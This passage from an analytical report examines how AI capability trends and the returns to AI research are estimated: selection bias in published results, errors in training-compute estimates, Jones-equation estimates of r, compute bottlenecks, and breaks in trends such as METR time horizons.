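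When Ho and colleagues included distilled models, which learn partly from the outputs of larger ones, they could add a fourth family, Qwen 2.5, with a slope of 0.15. Adding it narrowed the interval for the average considerably, to between 0.11 and 0.22. But three of the four families come from Meta, so the spread among them is weak evidence of how much slopes differ between companies.

### Which results reach the public

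The random-effects model also assumes that the available sources are a fair sample. Companies choose which charts to publish, and they have a marketing reason to leave out those in which more compute brings little improvement. Suppose slopes across tests average 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, with a standard deviation of 10, and companies publish only those above average. The published slopes would then average 28 and vary less than the full set, so the selection would bias the average upward and make the sources seem to agree more than they do.

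Samples that contain only the best models can have the opposite bias. Suppose models at one level of compute average 40% on a test, models with ten times as much compute average 60%, and scores at each level have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a leaderboard lists only models above 50%, the listed models will average about 55% at the lower level and 63% at the higher one. The slope falls from 20 points to 8 per tenfold increase in compute, because models with less compute make the list only if they are unusually good. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* says that its testing prioritizes frontier models and covers smaller ones less consistently. It also has much less compute data for closed models.

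Slopes measured on the same questions share any error that comes from those questions. If ten companies publish slopes on one year's AIME, all ten depend on the same 30 problems. Suppose the choice of problems shifts every slope together, with a standard deviation of 6 points per decade, and each company's own circumstances add an independent error with a standard deviation of 8 points. The average of the ten slopes then has a standard error of 6.5 points. An analyst who treated the slopes as independent would calculate about 2.5, because the shared error doesn't make the slopes differ from one another and so isn't captured by τ.

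### Errors in public estimates of training compute

The compute figures in such analyses may be too high. In December 2026, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high, and that most Claude models released that year used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, who worked on the 2020 scaling laws, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Anthropic had made a similar correction earlier, in a note that Willison (2025) published, saying that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model.

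Random errors in compute estimates flatten a slope, but overestimates of varying size can make it steeper or flatter. The overestimates probably grow with compute, because developers of smaller open models often publish enough detail for an accurate calculation, while outsiders have to guess for the largest closed models. Suppose true compute spans three decades, and the estimates are accurate at the low end but become steadily more inflated, reaching ten times the true value at the high end. The estimates then span four decades, and a true exponent of 0.4 appears as 0.3.

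Errors in compute estimates that affect only some companies can make the slope too steep. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic believes it trains models more efficiently than its competitors. Suppose two companies each have models at log₁₀ compute 0 and 1. One company's models score 0 and 0.2, and the more efficient company's models score 0.3 and 0.5. With accurate compute figures, the pooled slope is 0.2. If outsiders overestimate only the efficient company's compute, by 0.5 in log₁₀ units (a factor of about three), its higher scores are plotted at too much compute and the slope rises to 0.28.

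The same mistake would make algorithmic progress look slower than it was. In Ho and colleagues' model, overestimating a system's compute by a factor of three lowers its estimated algorithmic quality by 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18, which is about seven months of progress at their estimated rate. If the compute estimates were right for older models but three times too high for models released two years later, the true annual gain in algorithmic efficiency would be about 10-fold instead of 6-fold.

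## Historical estimates of the returns to AI research

To forecast recursive improvement, a forecaster needs to estimate the returns to research, r, which compare the growth of software efficiency (algorithmic progress) with the growth of the research effort behind it. Outsiders don't know either growth rate well.

### The Jones equation

Most estimates use an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity in whole economies:

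growth rate of A = θ·A^−β·E^λ

A is the efficiency of the software, such as the useful work it gets from a fixed amount of computing. E is the current research effort, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ is the elasticity of progress with respect to effort. It is below 1 if researchers working in parallel duplicate some of one another's work. The exponent β describes how much harder improvements become to find as A grows. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^−β. The constant θ sets the overall pace.

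The returns to research are r = λ/β. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, E is proportional to A, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which rises with A if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with an AI system that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, efficiency doubles, and the same chips can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months and progress slows. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half and progress speeds up. The number of papers needed triples with each doubling when r is about 0.63, and rises by half when r is about 1.7.

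While humans do the research, r can be estimated from growth rates alone. If efficiency (A) and effort (E) both grow at steady rates, the effect of rising effort (λ times the growth rate of E) must exactly offset the effect of ideas getting harder to find (β times the growth rate of A), so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of E. Economists usually state these rates in natural logarithms, in which 0.69 a year means doubling every year and 1.10 means tripling.

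### Chess, the best-measured case

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program with frequent data on both efficiency and research effort. Stockfish's developers measure how much each new version improves its playing strength. The paper converted these gains into efficiency, counting about 99 Elo points as a doubling. It measured research effort by the number of tests that volunteers' computers completed each day on proposed changes to the program.

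From 255 measurements of chess strength, Erdil and colleagues estimated β at 0.48, λ at 0.39 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. The 95% interval for r is roughly 0.53 to 1.12, so chess gives only weak evidence that r is below 1. A test rejected λ = 0 with a p-value of 0.004, which is evidence that effort matters at all. However, volunteers may run more tests when progress looks promising, which would distort the estimate, and Erdil and colleagues could not correct for this. The research input is also experiments, whereas an AI workforce would multiply the number of researchers, which may not have the same effect.

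Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, so the shortcut of dividing one growth rate by the other gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value. The shortcut fails because growth was not steady. With the fitted exponents, those two rates imply that the pace of progress was slowing by roughly 15% a year.

A long record doesn't help much if everything in it rises smoothly. Erdil and colleagues also fitted the equation to American productivity and the number of researchers from 1948 to 2014. The logarithms of the two series had a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 annual values held about as much information for separating β from λ as three unrelated ones. The estimate of r was about 0.25, but λ was negative in 6 of 100 bootstrap refits, which would mean that adding researchers slowed progress. A formal test could not rule out that researchers had no effect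 (p = 0.13). Staff and computing at AI companies have also grown together, rapidly and over far fewer years.

### Updating on a single data point

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average growth rate of efficiency over several years. They measured research effort by the number of authors publishing on each subject. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, their summary of the work, describes the method as a Bayesian update with a single data point.

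| Field | Efficiency doubled every | Median r | 90% interval | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | 1.45 |
| Reinforcement learning | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | 1.66 |
| Logic solvers | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | 4.17 |
| Linear programming | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | 1.51 |

One growth rate cannot determine the three unknowns θ, β and λ. Suppose research effort grew steadily by a factor of 148 over ten years while efficiency improved by a factor of 1,000. If efficiency also grew steadily, r is 1.4. But with λ at 1, an r of 2 fits the same totals exactly if efficiency was doubling every 3.3 years at the start and every 8 or 9 months at the end. An r of 1 also fits exactly if doublings slowed from every two and a half months to every 17 months. Distinguishing these histories would require measurements from the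 years in between.

The choice among such histories depends on the prior. Erdil and colleagues gave β and λ very wide priors, which put the median of r at 1 and its 90% range at 0.027 to 37.5. They centred their prior for the initial pace of progress on the pace that steady growth would require. This largely explains how one number could narrow the range of r for computer vision from 1,400-fold to threefold, and why the medians lie close to the ratios of growth rates or between those ratios and 1. Erdil and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of initial pace matters a lot, because under their method, slower progress tends to count as evidence of diminishing returns.

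The inputs are rough too. The two-year doubling time for logic solvers, which check whether a logical formula can be true, is based on another paper's remark that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. That remark was combined with the usual two-year doubling of hardware performance. The computer vision figure measures the compute needed to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure measures the amount of practice data. Neither measures how efficiently a finished model runs, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a fixed stock of chips. Epoch AI gives more weight to chess than to these four fields, which seems right.

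### Paper counts and laboratory budgets

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same method to language models, measuring research effort by the number of published papers on language processing and deep learning. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists their estimate of r as 1.89 (range 1.07 to 3.21). Their updated estimate for computer vision was 1.26 (range 0.73 to 2.09).

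Papers are a poor measure of the work inside AI companies, so Ho and Whitfill also tried the inputs of one laboratory. OpenAI's spending on compute had grown at about 1.3 a year since late 2022 and its staff at about 0.85. To combine the two, they needed the elasticity of research output with respect to each. If a company divides its budget efficiently, each elasticity equals that input's share of spending, which they guessed was 0.67 for compute and 0.33 for staff. With training efficiency growing at 1.1 a year, the shortcut gives

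r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

The guess about spending shares hardly affects this result. As compute's share rises from 0.59 to 0.75, their plausible range, r falls only from 0.99 to 0.93.

The share matters much more if the supply of compute for experiments stops growing. Ho and Whitfill considered a standard formula in which research output is proportional to compute^0.67 × labour^0.33. With compute fixed, ten times as much labour raises output only 2.1-fold. The exponent that determines whether progress accelerates is then 0.33 × r, or about 0.32. Multiplying by 0.33 would also reduce the estimate from language papers to 0.62, and even the top of its range to about 1.06.

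Neither measure of effort includes everything that contributed to progress. Language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip past layers and were developed largely in computer vision. A count of language papers therefore misses some of the relevant work, and OpenAI's budget misses what its staff learned from universities and competitors. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies, in which case total effort also grew more slowly and r is higher. For example, if half the relevant effort came from outside and grew at 0.3 a year, r would be 1.5 instead of 0.96. Methods from outside may count for less, though, because many have never been tried at the scale of the largest models.

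The calculation also assumes steady growth, which is why the shortcut gave the wrong answer for chess. With λ at 0.6, the same figures give an r of 1.12 if the pace of progress was rising by 10% a year, and 0.84 if it was falling by 10% a year. The spread of reasoning models may have sped up progress, but the available measurements are too coarse to show a change of that size.

### How Forethought arrived at 1.2

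Eth and Davidson adjust the historical estimates for factors those estimates omit. They start from the computer vision figure and allow up to a doubling for improvements made after pre-training and up to another doubling for new capabilities. Forethought's best guess is an r of 1 to 4, which falls to between 0.5 and 2 if the stock of hardware is constant.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, makes the adjustments one at a time.

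| Adjustment | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| None (computer vision) | 1.4 | Single-point estimate |
| Efficient training also yields more capable models (× 2) | 2.8 | Compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity |
| Improvements after pre-training (× 1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
| No growth in compute for experiments (× 0.75) | 3 | Judgement |
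| No growth in the scale of hardware (× 9/16) | 1.7 | Ratio of two published doubling times for image recognition |
| Software gets closer to its limits (− 0.5) | 1.2 | Guess that the limits are a factor of 10 billion away |

The estimate of 1.2 therefore depends more on the adjustments than on the data. The two upward adjustments nearly triple the starting value, and the three downward ones cut the result by 70%. Forecasters' most consequential disagreement is probably over the adjustment for experimental compute. Forethought reduces r by a quarter, while Ho and Whitfill's formula reduces it by two-thirds. Using the two-thirds reduction and keeping the other adjustments the same would lower the final estimate to about 0.5.

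Forethought treats r as log-uniformly distributed between 0.4 and 3.6, a factor of three either side of its median of 1.2. The resulting 58% chance that r is above 1 follows entirely from the chosen median and range. If each of the five adjustments had an independent standard error of 30%, combining them with the uncertainty in the starting value would give a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 4.5, so Forethought's range is not obviously too wide.

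These figures also cover more than the earlier ones, because they include new capabilities as well as lower costs. Forethought counts software as having "doubled" when it improves research as much as running twice as many copies would. Deciding how many copies a new capability is equivalent to requires judgement.

### Can labour replace compute?

How much a fixed supply of compute would limit AI researchers depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. σ is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, a large enough AI workforce can make up for a lack of compute, and whether progress accelerates depends on r. If σ is exactly 1, the cut Ho and Whitfill considered applies. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling no matter how many AI researchers there are, and progress can keep accelerating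 only if ideas get easier to find as the software improves.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their baseline regression compared research compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. Compute became much cheaper while wages rose, and companies bought far more compute per employee, so the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34.

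The second regression allowed for the growing size of the best models. Testing whether an idea works at the frontier may require an experiment close to frontier size, so Whitfill and Wu measured research compute in units of the training compute for a company's current models. Although each unit of compute had become cheaper, the cost of a frontier-scale experiment had risen faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that they could not easily use people instead. The estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is consistent with zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

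The disagreement is about what counts as an experiment, so more observations of the same kind would not settle it. Efficiency gains let researchers repeat an old experiment with less compute, and Forethought argues that AI researchers could also learn more from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that the same gains also increase the effective size of frontier models, so the number of frontier-scale experiments a company can run stays the same.

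The data are also weak, especially for the second regression. Whitfill and Wu set research compute at one third of training compute for every company and year, based on one press report about how OpenAI divided its compute in 2024. Training compute is therefore both a control and part of the quantity to be explained. Controlling for it leaves only headcount to be explained, so the estimate of −0.10 contains no independent information about research compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be badly wrong. The one-third figure is also in doubt, since Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

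The baseline result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this change moved σ from above the threshold to below it.

### Estimates from late 2026

Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is the most recent. It is for the efficiency of running models rather than training them, because the efficiency of running them determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. Few direct measurements exist, so Tadepalli pooled one direct measurement with three estimates from training. The last column of the table shows each of the four estimates divided by the growth of staff at AI companies, 0.86 a year.

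| Evidence on efficiency | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Compute to train language models to a fixed performance | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Compute to train image classifiers to a fixed performance | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Improvements that help equally at every scale | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The pooled growth rate is 0.92, which gives an r of 1.07 with a 95% range from 0.45 to 2.52. The first row uses prices from April 2024 to November 2025, while the staff figures mostly start in late 2022, so the periods do not match. The lowest figure leaves out improvements whose benefit grows with the size of the model. Tadepalli's model also does not include experimental compute, so this r should be lowered further if experiments are a bottleneck.

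Tadepalli adds a second condition, that AI must learn to do new research tasks fast enough that the remaining human work does not hold up progress. The estimated return for this condition is 3.45 (range 0.60 to 8.22). Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle, although both ranges include 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated r at 1 in September 2026, assuming that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. That is close to Tadepalli's 1.07 and to the 0.96 calculated from OpenAI's budget, but the agreement is weak evidence because all three calculations divide one growth rate by another and use similar estimates of training efficiency and of staff growth at the same few companies.

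Two other published efficiency figures would raise this estimate of r considerably. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold annual progress, which would raise their r to 2.1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses a doubling time of 4.5 months for training efficiency, which would give an r of 1.7.

The growth of research effort has also become harder to measure, because AI now does part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools grew 100-fold in six months. They had to leave this out because nobody outside the company knows how much it spends on those tools. If the tools made up 1% of research spending over that period, total effort would have grown at about 1.18 a year, and r would be 0.93. At 5%, effort would have grown at 1.5 a year, and r would be 0.73.

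### Experiments and data that would narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill argue that analysts have learned most of what they can from historical records and would now learn more from experiments. They suggest giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and comparing their progress. Random assignment would avoid the bias that arises when companies give more compute to projects that already look promising.

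An experiment of this kind could be useful with 40 teams working on the same training problem, a random half of which get four times as much compute. If progress varies between teams with the same budget by a typical factor of 1.65, the 95% interval for the elasticity of progress with respect to compute would be about ±0.23. A result of 0.67 would have an interval from 0.44 to 0.90. That would exclude the elasticity of 0.25 that Forethought's adjustment for experimental compute implies under the same formula, but would still allow a cut in r of anywhere from 44% to 90%.

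Randomizing researchers as well as compute would show whether one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues consider this the ideal design but an expensive one. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of human researchers. A survey would be cheaper still, and could ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If they expected 1.2 times the progress from doubling either input alone but twice the progress from doubling both, the inputs would be strong complements, because the separate gains multiply to only 1.44.

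Ho and Whitfill also propose measuring how much software progress comes from better data, and testing whether improvements found in small training runs carry over to large ones. Only a few companies have enough compute to run the second test at the frontier. No short experiment can measure β well, because measuring it requires observing ideas get harder to find as efficiency improves many times over.

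Laboratories already have much of the missing data. The list that Cunningham and colleagues would like them to publish includes:

- the training compute of models released since 2024, from which outsiders could calculate the growth of efficiency;
- the number of researchers and engineers, separate from other staff;
- spending on experiments and on running AI for internal research;
- total research spending, with an index of the prices the laboratory pays.

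To let others estimate the ratio of growth rates, a laboratory would need to disclose only how fast each input grew and its share of spending, not the absolute amounts. Separating β from λ requires more information. The chess data were sufficient because they were frequent and the number of tests did not rise in step with the program's strength. A laboratory could provide similar data by publishing monthly figures for efficiency and effort, including months in which it moved staff or compute away from research.

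## Breaks in scaling trends and forecasts of capability

A break is a point at which a trend's exponent or growth rate changes, and a recent one can affect a forecast more than any error in the measured slope. If AI systems' time horizons double every seven months, they grow 11-fold in 24 months, but if the doubling time has shortened to four months, they grow 64-fold. Several analysts think AI progress sped up in 2024, but their evidence comes from a few dozen models.

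### Power laws with bends

Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, joined several power laws into one smooth curve. With one break, the formula is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁·f)

Here a is the floor, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the exponent before the break. The break lies around x = d, and beyond it the exponent is c₀ + c₁. The parameter f sets how gradual the change is, and values near zero give a sharp corner. Each additional break adds three parameters.

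The table shows a curve with no floor whose exponent changes from 0.2 to 0.5 at x = 1,000, either sharply (f = 0.2) or gradually (f = 1).

| Input x | No break | Sharp break | Gradual break |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | 0.631 | 0.631 | 0.629 |
| 100 | 0.398 | 0.398 | 0.387 |
| 1,000 | 0.251 | 0.241 | 0.204 |
| 10,000 | 0.158 | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| 100,000 | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

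At x = 100, the sharp break has changed the curve by less than one part in a million, so no realistic measurement would reveal it. The gradual break has lowered the curve by 3%, but a straight line with a slightly higher exponent would fit those three points almost as well. By x = 100,000, both curves are at a quarter of the value the unbroken law predicts.

A formula with six parameters needs at least seven data points to leave any information about the noise. Caballero and colleagues fitted the scores of seven sizes of GPT-3 and predicted the score of the largest. This worked for some tasks, but they say many others would need considerably more points because their results vary more between training runs.

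In their comparison with four simpler formulas, the formula gave the most accurate extrapolation on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks, while the next best did so on 14%. On 20 language tasks, the figures were 75% and 10%. These percentages don't measure the size of the errors, which varied a lot. For one model tested on the ImageNet images, the typical error fell from about 13% with a plain power law to under 1% with the formula. For another, tested on a smaller collection called Caltech101, it rose from about 8% to 19%.

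Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is flexible enough to fit any smooth curve if it has enough breaks. A close fit is therefore weak evidence for it, and only its predictions of held-out points are a real test. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) criticizes most methods in the field for producing a single best curve without a range of uncertainty around it.

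Caballero and colleagues also tested how close to a break measurements must come to predict what follows it. They trained a small model to add four-digit numbers, averaging over 1,000 training runs at each training set size. The model began to improve much faster at around 415 training examples, but they could predict the later results only by including runs with at least 720 examples. In a simulation without noise, they still needed results up to about 415 examples. They conclude that nobody can currently extrapolate past a sharp break that lies well beyond the measured range.

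### Why searching for a break finds too many

The standard test for a past break is the Chow test, named after the economist Gregory Chow. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then separate lines to the data before and after a date chosen in advance. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce:

F = [(S₁ − S₂)/k] / [S₂/(n − 2k)]

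S₁ is the sum of squared residuals around the single line, and S₂ is the sum around the two separate lines. k is the number of parameters per line (two for a straight line), and n is the number of points.

The usual thresholds for F are valid only if the analyst chose the break date without looking at the data. Someone who tries every date and keeps the best one has in effect run many tests. Suppose 17 evenly spaced points follow a straight trend with independent noise, and an analyst looks for a bend anywhere in the middle 80% of the period. A test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% will then give false alarms about 20% of the time.

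Testing for a break at an unknown date requires a higher threshold than testing at a known one. In the simplest case, where the test looks for one jump in the average of a long series, the 5% threshold rises from 3.84 to almost 9. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks. For each number of breaks, their method finds the dates that minimise the total squared error, then uses corrected thresholds to decide whether one more break is justified. Each segment needs enough points for its own fit, and most records of AI progress are too short to provide them.

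### The acceleration in the capabilities index

Epoch AI looked for a break in its Capabilities Index, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 models set a new record. Epoch AI fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 dates for the point where they meet, and found that 8 April 2024 fit best. Growth was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after it. The 90% intervals are wide, running from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break and from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up.

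The evidence for a bend is moderate. Using AIC and counting the bend's date as a parameter, Epoch AI found the bend 13.5 times better supported than a single line. AICc, the version for small samples, reduces that ratio to about 2. In a test based on squared residuals, chance would produce such a large improvement in fit about 0.7% of the time if Epoch AI had chosen the date in advance. Allowing for the search over dates raises this to about 4%, assuming evenly spaced points with independent errors. The errors are probably not independent, because neighbouring models took many of the same tests.

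A steadily accelerating trend could also explain the result. Two lines that meet in the middle of the data capture 94% of the difference between a quadratic curve and the best straight line, so a break is hard to distinguish from steady acceleration with only 17 noisy points. If the trend were accelerating steadily, the fitted break would tend to fall near the middle of the period, December 2023, which is well inside the interval. Epoch AI left the comparison with a smooth curve for later work.

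The first reasoning models, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024, after the interval ends, although many people attribute the acceleration to reasoning models. The mismatch may arise because the fitted lines were required to meet. In a later analysis, with data to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models. The non-reasoning record rose by 6 points a year and the reasoning record by 14, and the reasoning line started almost 5 points higher. If the reasoning line is extended backwards, it crosses the other in February 2024. A formula that allows no jumps can therefore place a bend several months before a sudden jump in September.

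Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date, to four measures of capability. It tested each curve by fitting it to early data, predicting later results, then adding one more observation and repeating. Three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and a combination of mathematics tests. Across these three, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best. Other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch AI could not determine the growth rate precisely.

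The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break would have been hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers and companies can easily train models by reinforcement learning. Progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

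### A break in time horizons, or a change of tasks

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the time horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and said the trend might have sped up in 2024. To measure a time horizon, METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the AI system on the same tasks, and fits an S-curve to the system's success rate against the logarithm of human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

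In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced its 170 tasks with a revised set of 228. The table gives each doubling time, its 95% interval where METR published one, and the growth it would produce in 24 months.

| Models included | Old tasks | New tasks | Growth in 24 months, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days | 13-fold and 13-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 21-fold and 48-fold |
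| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 104-fold and 302-fold |

Changing the tasks more than doubled the two-year forecast based on models since 2023, although METR measured mostly the same models on both sets. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The change of tasks can't explain all of the acceleration, because the doubling time also shortens in later periods on the old tasks.

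Fits that start later show faster growth on either set, as they would with either a break or steady curvature. More recent data slightly favour a constant rate since 2023. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, lists doubling times of about 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023. If growth had kept speeding up, the 129-day figure should have been further below January's 131 days. But METR corrected an error in its calculations in March, so those two figures are not strictly comparable.

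Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four shapes to the logarithm of the time horizon. Moss found that they matched the data equally well, but their forecasts differ by years. The 95% interval for reaching a horizon of 125 years of human work runs from June 2031 to October 2033 if the trend is a straight line, and from July 2028 to March 2032 if it is quadratic.

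The time-horizon scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder by the same amount. Difficulty for AI systems rose steadily over most of the range but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

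A flat stretch like this could create an apparent break. Suppose a steadily improving system normally doubles its horizon every seven months, but doublings between 2 and 30 minutes require only a quarter of the usual improvement. The system would cross that range in about 7 months instead of 27, and its growth would then seem to slow. Such a stretch is probably not the main cause of the acceleration, because Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each system's ability directly and got a trend almost identical to METR's. They warn that tasks longer than the current ones could also have flat or steep stretches.

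The measurements are too noisy to show whether the trend has changed over short periods. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of the measure, estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. shash42 (2025), in *How to game the METR plot*, pointed out that only 14 of the original tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered most at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts the trend over several years but argues that the test can't show changes over shorter periods.

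Time horizons have become harder to measure as models have improved. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian say the series ended in May 2026 with Claude Mythos. Time horizons therefore can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down in the second half of 2026.

### Algorithms that help more at larger scale

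Slower growth in compute could cause the next break. Its effect depends partly on whether better algorithms multiply the value of compute by the same factor at every scale.

Suppose the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power 0.10 with an old algorithm and 0.12 with a new one. Both reach the same loss at some small budget, which we call 1. The old algorithm needs a budget of C^1.2 to match the new one at C, so the new one is C^0.2 times as efficient. That is a 4-fold gain at 1,000 times the small budget, 16-fold at a million times, and 63-fold at a billion times.

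Measured algorithmic progress then depends on how fast compute grows. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, say that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. At that rate, the new algorithm's advantage at the frontier grows by 32% a year even if nobody improves the algorithm. If compute grew by only 50% a year, the advantage would grow by 8%.

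Tadepalli's figures suggest that this effect could be large. Improvements that help equally at every scale raised efficiency by only about 9% a year, while the total gain in training efficiency for language models was about 2.7-fold a year. If both figures are right, most of the measured progress depends on scale. A forecaster who assumes that algorithms will keep improving at the old rate while compute growth slows would then be too optimistic. An efficiency estimate from frontier models would also overstate the gains for anyone training small ones.

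Slower compute growth could delay long time horizons by years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, investment 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold. Together, these raise effective compute about 11-fold a year. The table shows how long horizons would take to grow from 16 to 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, if investment stopped growing. It assumes that horizons double every seven months at the current rate of compute growth and follow a power law in effective compute.

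| Assumption | Growth of effective compute per year | Doubling time | Time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past trends continue | 11-fold | 7 months | 2 years |
| Investment flat, algorithms unaffected | 4.5-fold | 11 months | 3.2 years |
| Investment flat, algorithms slow in proportion to compute | 2.1-fold | 23 months | 6.4 years |

The last row applies if progress in algorithms comes from experiments or from gains that depend on scale, because both need growing compute. Historical data do little to distinguish the last two rows, since compute and algorithms improved together throughout the period. None of the rows accounts for AI systems doing a large share of the research, which could make up for some of the missing investment.

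### Allowing for breaks that have not happened yet

A forecaster can account for future breaks by choosing a prior for their frequency and size. A program then simulates many futures, each with its own breaks, and reports the range of outcomes.

If breaks in the trend arrive at random about once every four years, the chance of no break in the next two years is 61%. Without a break, the 131-day doubling time implies that the time horizon grows 48-fold over those two years. One break after a year would change this to 18-fold if it halved the growth rate, or 330-fold if it doubled the rate. An interval around the 131-day trend that ignores breaks covers only 23-fold to 113-fold growth.

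One break in four years of data leaves the frequency of breaks very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval runs from one every 160 years to one every nine months, so the chance of at least one break in the next two years could be anywhere between 1% and 94%. Other trends could provide more evidence, but only if they were chosen without regard to whether they had breaks. The curves of Caballero and colleagues are unsuitable because they mostly show the regions around breaks.

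Another approach averages the forecasts of several formulas. If we give Moss's straight and quadratic trends equal weight, the 95% interval for a 125-year horizon runs from about late 2028 to mid-2033, twice as wide as the interval for the straight line alone. A mixture like this allows for steady acceleration but not for sudden changes, unless one of the formulas includes them. The Bayesian approach to scaling curves mentioned above can cover both, because it trains a neural network on artificial curves drawn from a prior, and those curves can include breaks.

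Testing predictions against later data is the best way to set the weights, but the record allows few independent tests. Epoch AI's April 2026 report judged its curves mainly on predictions up to six months ahead. The tests for the index began in June 2024, so fewer than four separate six-month periods fit before the report came out. All of them fall during or just after the rise of reasoning models, so the ranking mostly measures how well each curve predicted that one change. The winning formula also depends on hindsight, since nobody could have fitted a line to reasoning models in June 2024, before any company had released one.

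### How earlier extrapolations fared

The table compares four simple forecasts with later results. The first two start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 with a time horizon of one hour on METR's newer tasks.

| Forecast | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
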